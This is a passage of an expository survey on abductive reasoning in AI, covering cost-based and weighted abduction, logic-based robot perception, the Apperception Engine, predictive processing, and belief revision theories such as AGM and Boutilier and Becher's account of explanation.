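| 2 | 4.00 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 40.00 | 3.92 |

Coincidence is the lower-cost explanation for one tick, but a clock costs less once there are two. Each extra tick adds 2 to the cost of coincidence and less than 0.05 to that of the clock, because the listener has to assume the clock only once. Gordon notes in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative* (2025) that merging two assumptions removes a factor from the product of probabilities, so when Stickel's method lowers the cost by merging, it also makes the explanation more probable.

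Charniak and Shimony (1990), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, proved a general version of the link between costs and probabilities. In cost-based abduction, the cost of a proof is the sum of the costs of its assumptions and of the rules it uses. They showed how to read these costs as probabilities, so that the cheapest proof corresponds to the most probable assignment in a matching Bayesian network, which is Pearl's "most probable explanation". Their later article, *Cost-based abduction and MAP explanation*, presents a best-first search for the cheapest proof, which always extends the most promising partial proof.

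The proof does not cover weighted abduction, because Charniak and Shimony give an assumption the same cost wherever it occurs. In weighted abduction the cost can vary, so assuming an aircraft cost 12 when it explained "plane" and 6 when it was part of an explanation of "taxied". If costs are negative logarithms, multiplying a cost by 1.2 means raising a probability to the power of 1.2, which has no counterpart in ordinary probability theory. According to Shree and colleagues, Ovchinnikova and others showed in 2013 that the weights cannot be probabilities. Varying costs helps with sentences like the one about the smart man, but a single number then has to represent both how plausible a statement is and how much it matters.

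### Where the numbers come from

Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues gave only informal guidelines for choosing weights. Gordon's probabilities have a clear meaning, but he set them by intuition and acknowledged that such estimates may be systematically biased. Shree and colleagues call their own numbers arbitrary. This is a serious weakness because these numbers determine which explanation the program chooses.

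Blythe and colleagues respond by translating weighted abduction into Markov logic, a formalism in which rules can be more or less strict. A situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable, but not impossible. If rule i has strength wᵢ, and nᵢ(x) counts the instances of that rule that hold in situation x, the probability of x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since programs can learn such strengths from examples, the translation offers a way to replace intuition with data.

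It also yields a formula for the weights in weighted abduction. A cause's weight is log Pᵢ / log P₀, where Pᵢ is the probability, given the observation, that this cause explains it, and P₀ is the probability that no known cause does. Suppose that 70 percent of wet lawns are due to rain, 10 percent to the sprinkler, and 20 percent to causes the robot has no rule for. Rain then has a weight of about 0.22 and the sprinkler about 1.43. If the wet lawn costs 10, rain costs 2.2, so the robot will assume rain even without further evidence. With these weights, unlike in Etcetera Abduction, a single observation can be worth explaining. However, Blythe and colleagues define the probabilities by how often statements occur together in the best interpretations of a collection of texts, so they needn't match how often it rains.

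Markov logic does not naturally distinguish what a program assumes from what it proves. A penalty on "John is smart" would apply even if the program had derived that statement from known facts. Blythe and colleagues therefore add a second version of each statement, which means that the statement is known without any assumptions, and this version cancels the penalty. They tested the translation on 14 published problems whose correct answers contain 22 assumptions. It found 18 of them, including all three for the taxiing plane, while an earlier translation by Kate and Mooney found 15. Both translations failed on two of the problems. The test was easy because the program had few rules beyond those that each problem required.

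### What the independence assumption distorts

Multiplying probabilities also requires exceptions to different rules to be independent. Suppose nine rains in ten wet both the lawn and the street, and the tenth is a drizzle that wets neither. The probability that rain wets both is then 0.9, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.81. With 20 such observations the true probability is still 0.9, while the product is 0.12, so the program underestimates the probability of rain by a factor of more than seven.

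Other dependencies make the program's estimate too high instead of too low. If a sensor keeps the sprinkler off on rainy nights, rain and the sprinkler never occur together, but the program assigns the combination a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 unless a rule excludes it.

A third distortion affects observations that the program leaves unexplained. Multiplying the priors of 20 ticks treats them as independent, although ticks may well come in runs for reasons that no rule mentions. This makes unexplained ticks seem less probable than they are, which biases the program toward any common cause that its rules do contain. For example, a program whose only rule about ticking concerns clocks will attribute the ticking of a cooling radiator to a clock.

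Gordon defends using a simple formula, saying it may be more appropriate when the task is only to rank hypotheses. Errors in the products matter only if they change the order. They are unlikely to do so when one clock is favoured over 20 coincidences by a factor of about 10<sup>36</sup>, but they can when two explanations have similar scores.

### Too many explanations to compare

Gordon's program can barely handle the 20 ticks, although it has only one rule about clocks. Whenever two assumptions could be the same, the program considers both the case where they are and the case where they aren't. Two ticks therefore have five explanations: both come from one clock, each comes from a different clock, neither comes from a clock, only the first comes from a clock, or only the second does. Three ticks have 15 explanations, five have 203 and ten have 678,570. Each explanation is a way of sorting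 the ticks into groups, one for each imagined clock and one for the ticks without a clock. There are about 475 trillion ways to do this for 20 ticks, and a program that examined a million every second would need 15 years.

Integer linear programming can avoid listing every explanation. It represents each choice, such as "assume this clock" or "these two clocks are the same", as a variable that is 0 or 1, and writes the logic as linear constraints. A general-purpose solver then looks for the best combination and can rule out many bad ones at once. Shree and colleagues credit Inoue and Inui with applying this to weighted abduction in 2013, and Inoue and Gordon with a version for Etcetera Abduction in 2017. Integer linear programming allows much longer inputs, but the number of possible mergers still limits how long they can be. Twenty imagined clocks already form 190 pairs that might be identical.

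Incremental search isn't guaranteed to find the best explanation. By default, Gordon's program takes four observations at a time, finds the ten best explanations of them, and keeps only those. It then finds the ten best ways to extend these to the next four observations, and repeats this until no observations are left. It finds the single clock behind the 20 ticks in a couple of seconds.

The program can discard an explanation before the evidence for it arrives. Suppose that a leaking water main wet the lawn on Monday, but the leak ranked only eleventh among the explanations of that morning's readings, so the robot dropped it. When an enormous water bill comes on Friday, the robot may well assume a leak, but it can no longer attribute the bill and the wet lawn to the same leak, because all its remaining explanations of Monday's readings involve some other cause. Keeping more explanations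 or taking more observations at a time reduces this risk but slows the program down. Shree and colleagues report that Gordon nevertheless found near-optimal explanations for several dozen observations with modest settings.

This kind of search suits an agent that receives observations over time and has to understand its situation "at each instant". But it does less than Hobbs asked for, because the agent explains its latest observations in light of a few favoured explanations of the earlier ones, instead of explaining all the observations together.

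### Who writes the background theory

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the rules for each case by hand. Shree and colleagues wrote 80 rules for a 75-word paragraph from a news article about the taxi company Uber. They tried to phrase the rules generally, but included only those that the intended interpretation required. They also translated the sentences into logic themselves, because an automatic parser was right only about 80 percent of the time. The program then inferred, among other things, that "this fundamental problem" in the next paragraph referred to the damage that Uber's lack of control over its drivers does to its service.

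Gordon's work has the same limitation. For a set of 100 questions about the behaviour of animated shapes, he wrote 136 rules for the inferences those questions needed and another 116 to supply prior probabilities. In 2025 he described a later experiment in which the program used 81 rules to interpret 76 actions in a short animated film. Its interpretation roughly matched that of human viewers, but he says he wrote the rules specifically for that film and that they would not produce humanlike interpretations of any other. These results show that the search can assemble a sensible explanation when given the right rules, but they are weak evidence that an agent with general knowledge would pick out the right rules for itself.

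Researchers have tried to get rules in bulk from existing dictionaries and databases. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, Blythe and colleagues used tens of thousands of rules derived from FrameNet, a database of typical situations and the roles that people and things play in them. At first, only two or three problems finished running on a laptop. After the researchers removed irrelevant rules and simplified the rest, 28 of the first 100 finished.

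## Perception as explanation, from sensor readings to objects and laws

Hobbs's programs start from sentences that researchers have already translated into logic, whereas a robot starts from numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. Hobbs's first claim is that understanding a situation means explaining what one perceives. This claim is least obvious when applied to sensor readings, because seeing a block on a table does not feel like explaining anything.

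Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, argued that perceivers make inferences without noticing, which he called unconscious inference. The eye receives a pattern of light, and the perceiver concludes that the objects that would normally cause such a pattern are there. Psychologists who agreed with him mostly took the inference to be either deduction or the sorting of things into classes by their features. From the 1980s, some AI researchers proposed that it was abduction instead.

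### Explanations in layers

In *A layered abduction model of perception*, the computer scientist John Josephson developed this proposal by dividing the interpretation of each sense's data into layers. Each layer forms the hypothesis that best explains the data from below, with help from neighbouring and higher layers. For a camera, one layer might explain changes in brightness as edges, the next might explain the edges as surfaces, and a third might explain the surfaces as solid objects. Where channels from two senses meet, one hypothesis can explain data from both. For example, the hypothesis that a sprinkler is running can explain both a hiss in the microphone and a moving arc of light in the camera.

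Guidance from higher layers matters because errors accumulate from one layer to the next. If there is already good evidence for a sprinkler at a higher layer, a lower layer can interpret a faint arc as water rather than a scratch on the lens. Josephson calls perception a kind of "compiled cognition", roughly, problem-solving that has become automatic. He based the model on successful programs for diagnosis and for interpreting medical tests, but had not yet implemented it.

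### A robot explains what its sensors report

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist in London, carried a similar idea through to a real robot in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation*. His basic condition has the same form as the logical version of abduction:

Σ ∧ Δ ⊨ Γ

Γ is the sensor data, Σ is a background theory of how objects affect the sensors, Δ describes the objects' shapes and locations, and ⊨ means "entails". If the robot moves, Σ must also describe what its motors do, and the robot adds a record of its actions to the left-hand side.

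In *Noise, Non-Determinism and Spatial Uncertainty* (1997), Shanahan works through an example with the Khepera, a miniature robot with two drive wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects. The robot drives up to a wall, turns and follows it. Halfway through the turn, its left sensor switches on, which is the only event the robot has to explain.

| Time | Action | Sensors | What the robot concludes |
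|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–3000 | Drives forward | No event | Nothing is within range on either side of its path |
| 4000–5000 | Turns on the spot | Left sensor switches on at 4500 | An object's boundary is near the left sensor from then on |
| 6000–8000 | Drives forward | No event | A boundary runs along the left of its path, and nothing is near on the right |

The absence of a sensor event is also evidence. Shanahan requires the explanation to entail that no other sensor events occurred, which rules out explanations that posit objects the robot would have detected.

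A noisy sensor reading near a threshold would fluctuate above and below it and produce many events, so Shanahan uses two thresholds. The sensor switches on above the higher one and switches off only below the lower one. The motors are also imprecise. If the robot travels 0.01 of its own radius per unit of time, give or take 5 percent, then after 2,000 units it has covered between 19 and 21 radii. The theory gives only this range, so a precise observation does not follow from it, and the explanation must also include assumed values for the noise. The robot then discards these values and keeps only the bounds. Its map therefore has walls with uncertain positions, and a single explanation covers many exact maps that would fit the data.

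### Half a block in shadow

A robot with a camera can't reasonably be expected to explain every reading. In *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation*, Shanahan therefore relaxes Hobbs's demand for a complete explanation and asks the robot to pick out only the objects that matter for its goals.

Shanahan's test case is a two-coloured block on a cluttered table, with half of the block almost lost in shadow. The edge detector finds most of the outline of the bright half, including the line where the colours meet. The correct hypothesis is that the block continues into the shadow, but the hypothesis that it ends where the colours meet looks better at first because it explains that line as one of the block's edges. Making the detector more sensitive everywhere would reveal the missing lines, but it would also pick up more of the table's wood grain than the robot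 could sort through.

The program instead works out where each hypothesis predicts an edge and increases the detector's sensitivity only there. If the block ended at the colour boundary, there should be a vertical edge below one of its corners, but the detector finds none. If the block continued, one of its long edges should extend past the boundary, and the detector now finds a faint line there.

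A simplified example with six image features shows the arithmetic:

| Feature | Strength | Predicted by A | Predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

At first the program ignores features weaker than 0.4. It averages the strengths of the remaining features that a hypothesis explains, then multiplies the average by 1 − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of those features, to favour hypotheses that explain more. Here n is 3 for both, so A scores 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54, and B scores 0.75 × 0.78, or about 0.58. The program then checks the faint features. Feature 1 is strong enough to count as present now that A predicts it, while feature 6 is so weak that it counts against B. After one round of feedback A leads by 0.58 to 0.56, and the scores settle at 0.80 for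 A and 0 for B.

Shanahan concedes that the zero is an artefact of the thresholds and that this formula is ad hoc. His alternative uses probabilities. A hypothesis needs a noise assumption for each feature it fails to explain, and an abnormality assumption for each predicted feature that is missing. After the check, A needs one such assumption, for feature 5, and B needs three. If each assumption has a probability of 0.5, the odds are 0.5 to 0.125, which gives A a probability of 0.8. If each has a probability of 0.1, A's probability is 0.99. A is more probable in both cases, but how much more depends on the probability chosen for the assumptions.

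Shanahan's method also allows larger actions than adjusting an edge detector. The robot finds a point on which rival hypotheses disagree and acts to settle it, for example by moving its camera or looking up a fact. In *A Logic-Based Formulation of Active Visual Perception*, Shanahan and Randell describe how a humanoid robot can learn more about objects by interacting with them. Testing hypotheses this way applies Peirce's cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test to perception. Shanahan had tried the method only in limited experiments, and found that the first scoring formula was quite sensitive to its settings.

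Robots could also save effort by explaining only what surprises them, an approach closer to Peirce's than to Hobbs's. *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents* (Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton, 2012) describes a hypothetical firefighting robot that expects a moderate fire but sees flames near the ceiling and feels the heat rising fast. It simulates a room in which everything is about to ignite, finds that this would produce both signs, and leaves. However, the robot can be surprised only if it has formed a relevant expectation, and it could form a virtually limitless number of them. People can miss conflicts too. In an experiment the paper cites, adults overlooked a contradiction in a short passage that attributed superconductivity first to cooling and later to heating.

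### Finding the objects and the laws together

Josephson and Shanahan take the laws as given. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) presents the Apperception Engine, a program that receives only a sequence of sensor readings. It must infer both the laws, by induction, and the initial state, by abduction.

A theory here consists of a list of objects and properties, a set of initial facts, rules, and constraints. Some rules determine what else is true at the same moment, while causal rules determine what will be true at the next one. A fact remains true until something incompatible with it becomes true. Running the theory from its initial facts generates a complete history, and the theory explains the readings if the history includes all of them.

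Evans and colleagues hold that explaining the readings is not enough to make sense of them. The theory must also satisfy four unity conditions:

1. Spatial unity: at every moment, a chain of relations links each object to every other object.
2. Conceptual unity: every property and relation appears in some constraint, such as "a sensor is either on or off, and never both".
3. Static unity: every momentary state obeys all the constraints and all the rules about a single moment.
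4. Temporal unity: causal rules, which apply to all objects at all times, connect each state to the next.

Unlike weighted abduction, the engine rejects any theory that fails its test of coherence.

### Two sensors and three theories

In one example, the engine receives readings from two sensors over ten moments, with some missing. The table shows in brackets the values one theory supplies for the missing readings.

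| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | (on) | off | on | on | (off) | on | on | off | on | (on) |
| Sensor B | (on) | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | (off) | (on) |
| Unseen C | (off) | (on) | (on) | (off) | (on) | (on) | (off) | (on) | (on) | (off) |

According to this theory, there is a third sensor that nobody can read. The three sensors form a ring, and at each step every sensor takes on its neighbour's previous state: B copies A, C copies B, and A copies C. The theory's size is the number of its initial facts plus the number of statements in its rules. It has six initial facts (three states and three links) and two rules with three statements each, so its size is 12.

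Two other theories fit just as well. In one, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, which show up as on, on and off, and the two sensors start at different points. This theory has a complexity of 16. In the other, the sensors move around a ring of three cells, two black and one white, and a sensor is on while it is in a black cell. This theory has a complexity of 17.

All three theories predict the same readings forever, so more data from A and B could never distinguish them. The engine would choose the theory with the unseen sensor only because it is the simplest, and whether simpler theories are more likely to be true is a separate question.

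The unity conditions also allow theories that offer no insight. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a theory that satisfies the conditions, because one can always invent a separate hidden state for each sensor at each moment. Suppose a sensor reads on, off, on, off, on, off, on. A theory with seven hidden states has length 28, while "on is followed by off, and off by on" has length 5. The longer theory in effect just lists the readings, and only its length excludes it. By this definition, an agent can therefore have a coherent explanation of everything it has observed without understanding any of it. This counts against the first claim unless "explanation" means a reasonably short one.

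### How the engine searches, and how well it does

The engine begins with a template that limits how many objects, properties and rules a theory may have and how long the rules may be. A general-purpose logic solver finds the simplest theory that fits the template and makes sense of the readings. The engine then tries more complex templates until time runs out, and keeps the simplest theory it has found. It has to continue after its first success because a more complex template sometimes allows a simpler theory. For the two sensors, it first found a version of the theory with hidden states, and only later one with an unseen sensor.

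The input is already partly interpreted, because someone must first convert the readings into statements such as "sensor A is on" and tell the engine that a sensor cannot be on and off at the same time. Without that second step, the engine could assume that every sensor is always both on and off, which would account for any sequence of readings.

Evans and colleagues tested the engine in five domains, counting an answer as correct only if every hidden value was right.

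| Domain | Task | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Predict the next state of 11 cells in a ring, without knowing which cells are neighbours | 256 | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | Predict the loudness of every drum or note | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter puzzles | Continue a sequence such as a, a, b, a, b, c, a, b, c, d | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding | Predict light and touch sensors attached to the same set of cells | 20 | 85.0% |
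| Occlusion | Locate moving objects while others hide them | 20 | 90.0% |

In one automaton, the engine worked out which cells were neighbours and found two rules. A cell that is off turns on if its neighbour on one particular side is on, and a cell that is on turns off if both its neighbours are on. All other cells stay as they are.

The four baselines, two simple guessing rules and two small neural networks, all did much worse. But each network had to learn from a single sequence, and the average input in every domain was under 300 bits. The comparison shows that strong built-in assumptions help when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about networks that have learned from large amounts of other data. Evans and colleagues describe the result on the letter puzzles as human-level, citing an earlier study of 25 students who attempted a dozen such puzzles.

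They also switched off parts of the engine. Without conceptual unity, accuracy fell to 5.3 percent on the automata and to zero on the music, because no fact ever stops being true if facts can't exclude one another. Without spatial unity, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points on the automata and letter puzzles, and stayed the same on the music, where the supplied background knowledge already guaranteed spatial unity. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), a companion paper, concludes that all four conditions are vital. These figures support that conclusion for conceptual unity, but only weakly for spatial unity, which seems closest to Hobbs's idea of a single coherent situation.

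Scale is a more serious limit. One of the larger theories, for the tune "Three Blind Mice", had only 10 rules and 34 initial facts. The engine had up to four hours for each problem. The number of ways to apply a rule grows exponentially with its number of variables. For example, 11 objects can fill three variables in 1,331 ways and five variables in 161,051 ways. A camera image with thousands of points would be far too large for this version.

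The basic engine cannot cope with errors either. If one of 20 readings is wrong, it invents hidden states that count the steps up to the error. A second version minimises the length of the theory plus a penalty for each reading the theory gets wrong. On ten simple sequences, this version stayed 88 percent accurate with up to 30 percent of the readings mislabelled, but it needed about 30 steps to learn what the basic version learned from 10. Neither version models the agent's own actions, so a household robot could not use either to learn that leaving the hose on wets the lawn.

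### Later systems that learn rules

Later researchers have relaxed some of these limits, though in separate systems. The agent in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) learns while it acts in MiniHack, a collection of small game worlds. When it fails to predict an event, it invents candidate rules, and it deletes rules that make false predictions. In one run, its prediction error fell to zero by step 20.

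*XLOG* (2026) addresses the need for ready-made symbols. From surveillance video data, the system learns rules about when events begin and end, together with a neural network that classifies whether people are close to each other. The network is trained without labelled examples of closeness, only on how well rules that use its outputs explain the events labelled in each frame. The system therefore learns part of its perceptual vocabulary by explaining, although it still relies on people to label the events.

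A program may not find the right rules even with a larger dataset. In *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a program called RULES learned from 1,024 artificial sequences in which known rules generated about 30 percent of the events and the rest were noise. The rules it learned matched true ones, but it often shortened long conditions and sometimes missed a rule altogether. Language-model agents can also discover rules by experimenting.

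Learners without built-in logic can also find hidden properties, but may need far more experience. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) gave an agent 27 objects and six experiments. Three hidden properties (mass, charge and size) determined the results, but the agent saw each object only as a number. The researchers wanted it to identify these properties as well as predict the results, and gave it five million rounds to learn the 162 combinations of object and experiment.

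### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. It also describes perception as layered, but each layer constantly predicts the activity of the layer below. Only the prediction error travels upwards, and the higher layer adjusts its estimate to reduce that error. Errors in more reliable signals count for more.

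Suppose the household robot expects a soil moisture of 20, with a variance of 4, and its sensor reads 30, with a variance of 1. The variance measures how uncertain each number is. The robot looks for the estimate m that minimises

(30 − m)² / 1 + (m − 20)² / 4,

which is 28. If the sensor were noisier, with a variance of 16, the best estimate would be 22. When the uncertainties have the usual bell shape, this estimate is also the most probable value, so the method amounts to Pearl's version of abduction for quantities that vary continuously. But the robot keeps more than the winning value. It also keeps a variance, here 0.8, which tells it how far to trust the estimate.

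The Apperception Engine keeps only its best theory. Evans and colleagues say that a probability distribution over rival theories would be more ambitious, but would take too much computation to be practical for now. Predictive processing avoids much of this computation by assuming that the uncertainty has a simple shape. That assumption works better for moisture levels than for a choice between an unseen sensor and a ring of coloured cells.

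Evans and colleagues also argue that predicting one's sensor readings is only a sign of having made sense of them. In their example, three very different theories about the two sensors make identical predictions, which supports this claim. However, full versions of predictive processing minimise error but also penalise estimates that depart far from prior expectations, much as the noise-tolerant engine penalises long theories.

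### The objection that perception needs no inference

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected an assumption behind all these accounts, that the senses deliver too little information and the perceiver must supply the rest. In his theory, known as direct or ecological perception, the light reaching a moving animal has enough structure to specify its surroundings, so the animal only has to detect that structure.

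In the best-known example, an object of width S approaches at a steady speed v. At distance Z, it fills an angle of about S/Z in the field of view, and that angle grows at a rate of about Sv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives Z/v, the time left until the object arrives. If a ball fills two degrees and that angle is growing by half a degree per second, the ball will arrive in about four seconds. A robot could dodge it without any hypothesis about its size, distance or speed.

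The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1981 that a perceiver detects properties of the light and must infer properties of the surroundings from them. They also argued that Gibson had set no limit on what an animal can "pick up" directly, so he could claim that his theory accounted for any perception. A defender of Gibson can answer that dividing one number by another is not reasoning from premises. The division gives the right time only if the speed is steady, but the robot never has to consider whether it is. This part of the dispute is largely about whether an assumption built into a mechanism counts as an inference.

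Gibson's emphasis on movement weakens Shanahan's example. The block is ambiguous partly because the robot has only a single still image, and Shanahan notes that motion would provide valuable further information. A robot that moved its head might see where the block ended without comparing any hypotheses. But movement will not reveal what wet the lawn during the night. If rain and the hose leave the grass looking the same, the robot cannot tell which it was from the light reaching its camera, and has to draw on something it already believes.

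## Explanation and belief revision

The robot's existing beliefs may be wrong. Suppose it believes that the sprinkler ran in the night and that the lawn is always wet after the sprinkler runs. In the morning, its sensor reports a dry lawn. No hypothesis can explain a dry lawn while the robot keeps both beliefs, because together they entail that the lawn is wet. The robot could give up one of the beliefs, reject the reading, or conclude that the lawn has dried since. Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information, and giving up old beliefs that conflict with it.

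### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory of belief revision in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. K can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence A, together with everything that then follows. It removes nothing, so if A contradicts K, the result is a set that contains every sentence.
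- Contraction removes a sentence, and enough others that K no longer entails it.
- Revision adds A and keeps the beliefs consistent. The agent can do this by first contracting K to remove "not A" and then expanding it with A.

AGM has eight postulates for revision. In plain words, they require the following:

1. The new set contains everything that follows from it.
2. It contains A. This is the success postulate.
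3. It contains nothing that would not follow from simply adding A to the old beliefs.
4. If A does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
5. The new set is consistent, unless A contradicts itself.
6. Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.
7. The last two postulates together concern a pair of sentences, A and B. Revising by "A and B" must give the same result as revising by A and then adding B, provided that B does not contradict the result of the first step.

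If the robot accepts that the lawn is dry, these postulates don't determine whether it should stop believing that the sprinkler ran or that the sprinkler always wets the lawn. To choose, it needs to know which belief it is less willing to give up, or in AGM's terms, which is more "entrenched".

A plausibility ordering represents the same information. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, by how normal, or plausible, the agent finds them. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. To revise by A, it finds the most plausible worlds where A is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proved that if the ordering includes every logically possible world and can compare any two, the revisions it produces are exactly those that satisfy the postulates.

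In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) gives an example that ranks possible worlds by number, with 0 the most plausible. A woman believes that her book and glasses are both on the patio, so that world has rank 0. The world in which both are inside has rank 1, and the worlds in which they are in different places have rank 2. If she learns that the book is inside, the most plausible remaining world is the one with rank 1, so she concludes that the glasses are inside too.

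### Explanations as reasons to revise

Boutilier and Becher had objected that few explanations hold without exception. In place of entailment, Boutilier and Becher ask what the agent would come to believe if it revised its beliefs. On their definition, A explains B when three conditions hold:

1. The agent takes the same attitude to both. It believes both, disbelieves both or is undecided about both.
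2. Revising by A would bring belief in B.
3. Revising by "not B" would bring belief in "not A".

Their main example is wet grass. The ranks below are made up, but they reproduce the example's results. At first, the robot believes that it didn't rain, the sprinkler stayed off, the lawn is uncovered and the grass is dry.

| Rank | Rain | Sprinkler | Lawn covered | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Off | No | Dry |
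| 1 | Yes | Off | No | Wet |
| 1 | No | On | No | Wet |
| 1 | No | Off | Yes | Dry |
| 2 | Yes | On | No | Wet |
| 2 | Yes | Off | Yes | Dry |
| 2 | No | On | Yes | Dry |

All other worlds have rank 3 or higher. Rain explains wet grass because the grass is wet in the most plausible world with rain. Rain on a covered lawn does not explain it, because the grass is dry in the most plausible world with both rain and a cover. The robot can offer rain as an explanation without mentioning the cover, because rainy worlds with a covered lawn are less plausible than the one with an uncovered lawn. The ordering therefore serves much the same purpose as Hobbs's et cetera condition, which a program has to assume each time it uses a rule.

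The sprinkler also explains wet grass, and so does the combination of rain and sprinkler. Boutilier and Becher prefer the most plausible explanations, and they consider an explanation as plausible as the most plausible world in which it is true. Rain and the sprinkler each have rank 1, and the two together have rank 2, so the combination is less plausible than either alone.

If the robot finds the grass wet, the two wet worlds at rank 1 become the most plausible to it. It then believes that either it rained or the sprinkler ran, but not both, and it doesn't choose between them. The robot accepts the observation and explains it in a single step, because the most plausible worlds in which the grass is wet contain the most plausible causes.

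### Explaining what the agent already believes

So far the robot has been looking for a hypothetical explanation, a belief it could adopt that would make it believe the grass is wet. The first condition matters when the robot believes that the grass is dry but is undecided about the sprinkler. Learning that the sprinkler ran would not contradict anything it believes, so by the fourth postulate it would still believe that the grass is dry. The sprinkler therefore can't explain wet grass for this robot.

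A factual explanation accounts for something the agent already believes, and must itself be a belief. Suppose the robot believes that it rained, that the sprinkler stayed off and that the grass is wet. The second condition cannot pick out an explanation here, because revising by something the robot already believes changes nothing. The robot would still believe that the grass is wet, so any of its beliefs would pass, even "grass is green". To find a real explanation, the robot could imagine giving up its belief in the wet grass and ask what would restore it, but AGM does not settle how to revise beliefs that have already changed once. Boutilier and Becher prove that the third condition gives the same answer in one step. If the robot learned that the grass was dry, it would stop believing that it rained but still believe that the sprinkler stayed off, so only the rain explains the wet grass.

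Boutilier and Becher argue that an existing belief can be an explanation, although a common view of abduction rules this out because such a belief gives the agent no new information. They reply that an agent doesn't usually accept an observation until it has found and accepted an explanation. Until then, the observation fits poorly with its other beliefs. A factual explanation records how the agent came to accept the observation.

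Boutilier and Becher go further than Hobbs's first claim, that explanation is necessary for understanding a situation. They suggest that an agent usually needs an explanation even to believe an observation. This fits surprising reports better than direct perception. A robot told that the lawn has turned blue might reasonably wait for an explanation, but a robot standing in wet grass should be able to believe that the grass is wet before it knows why. Their formal definition doesn't require the robot to wait either, since it counts every observation as an explanation of itself.

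### Two gaps in the definition

That last feature is a weakness. "The grass is wet" meets all three conditions as an explanation of wet grass, and no other explanation can be more plausible. Similarly, no hypothesis in Etcetera Abduction can be more probable than a single observation that it entails. Boutilier and Becher treat this as a question of what is useful to say. They would exclude such explanations when they are uninformative, but keep them for facts that the agent has to accept without further explanation.

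The definition also ignores the direction of cause and effect. If a robot believes that it rained and that the grass is wet, then under the definition the rain explains the wet grass, but the wet grass also explains the rain. This is because accepting either one would restore a lost belief in the other. Boutilier and Becher suggest that an account of interventions could distinguish cause from effect, since making it rain would wet the grass but wetting the grass with a hose wouldn't make it rain.

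They are less troubled that explanations vary with the agent's expectations. If it usually rains and someone usually covers the lawn, the natural explanation of wet grass is that someone took the cover off, even though the physics hasn't changed. In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) describe a floor that is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, while Tom noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Their housemate Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by mentioning the rain, and to Tom by mentioning the hole.

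Shvo and colleagues keep only the requirement that, after revising by A, the agent believes B and its beliefs are consistent. This allows for many kinds of agent, but it brings back the "grass is green" problem for anything the agent already believes.

### Weaker and more limited explanations

Gärdenfors had already proposed that explanations depend on an agent's beliefs, but in his weaker, probabilistic version, an explanation only has to make the observation more probable than it was before. Suppose the grass is wet on one morning in ten, but on three in ten after a light shower. The shower explains wet grass under Gärdenfors's definition but not under Boutilier and Becher's, because a robot that learned only of the shower would still expect dry grass.

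They recognise a weaker kind of explanation for such cases, which only has to make the observation possible. For example, Fred usually shops at the nearest of three supermarkets, but today he went to one of the other two. The hypothesis that he dislikes the service at the nearest one explains why he might have gone where he did, even though it doesn't predict which of the other two he would choose.

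Hector Levesque's *A Knowledge-Level Account of Abduction* (1989) varies a different part of the definition, the notion of belief. It distinguishes what an agent believes explicitly from what it believes implicitly, which includes the consequences it has not worked out. An agent that explains using only its explicit beliefs may miss explanations, but the search is tractable in some cases where a standard method is not. Levesque also proves that repeating this limited kind of abduction can recover the implicit beliefs, since an agent believes something implicitly exactly when repeated abduction eventually leads to something it believes explicitly. This account is more realistic than AGM for an agent that has to understand its situation at each instant, because AGM agents believe every consequence of their beliefs at once.

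### Taking in the observation with its explanation

Maurice Pagnucco, in a 1996 doctoral thesis, made explanation part of the operation that adds beliefs. Bayerkuhnlein, Özçep and Wolter (2026), in *But Not Because You Said So!*, state his definition of abductive expansion. When an agent with beliefs K receives an observation O:

- If some E is consistent with K, and K and E together entail O, the agent adds one such E and everything that follows.
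- If there is no such E, the agent changes nothing.

Suppose the robot knows that rain wets the lawn but has no beliefs about last night's weather. When it finds the lawn wet, ordinary AGM expansion would add only "the lawn is wet". Abductive expansion can add "it rained", from which it follows that the lawn is wet. The robot then also has a belief about the cause, but that belief may be false.

The definition sets few limits on what counts as an explanation. O itself qualifies whenever it is consistent with K, and so does "the lawn is wet and it is Tuesday", if the robot has no contrary belief about the day. In *Artificial explanations*, Páez (2008) argues that both Pagnucco's and Gärdenfors's accounts conflict with how philosophers have understood explanation and with how scientists explain things.

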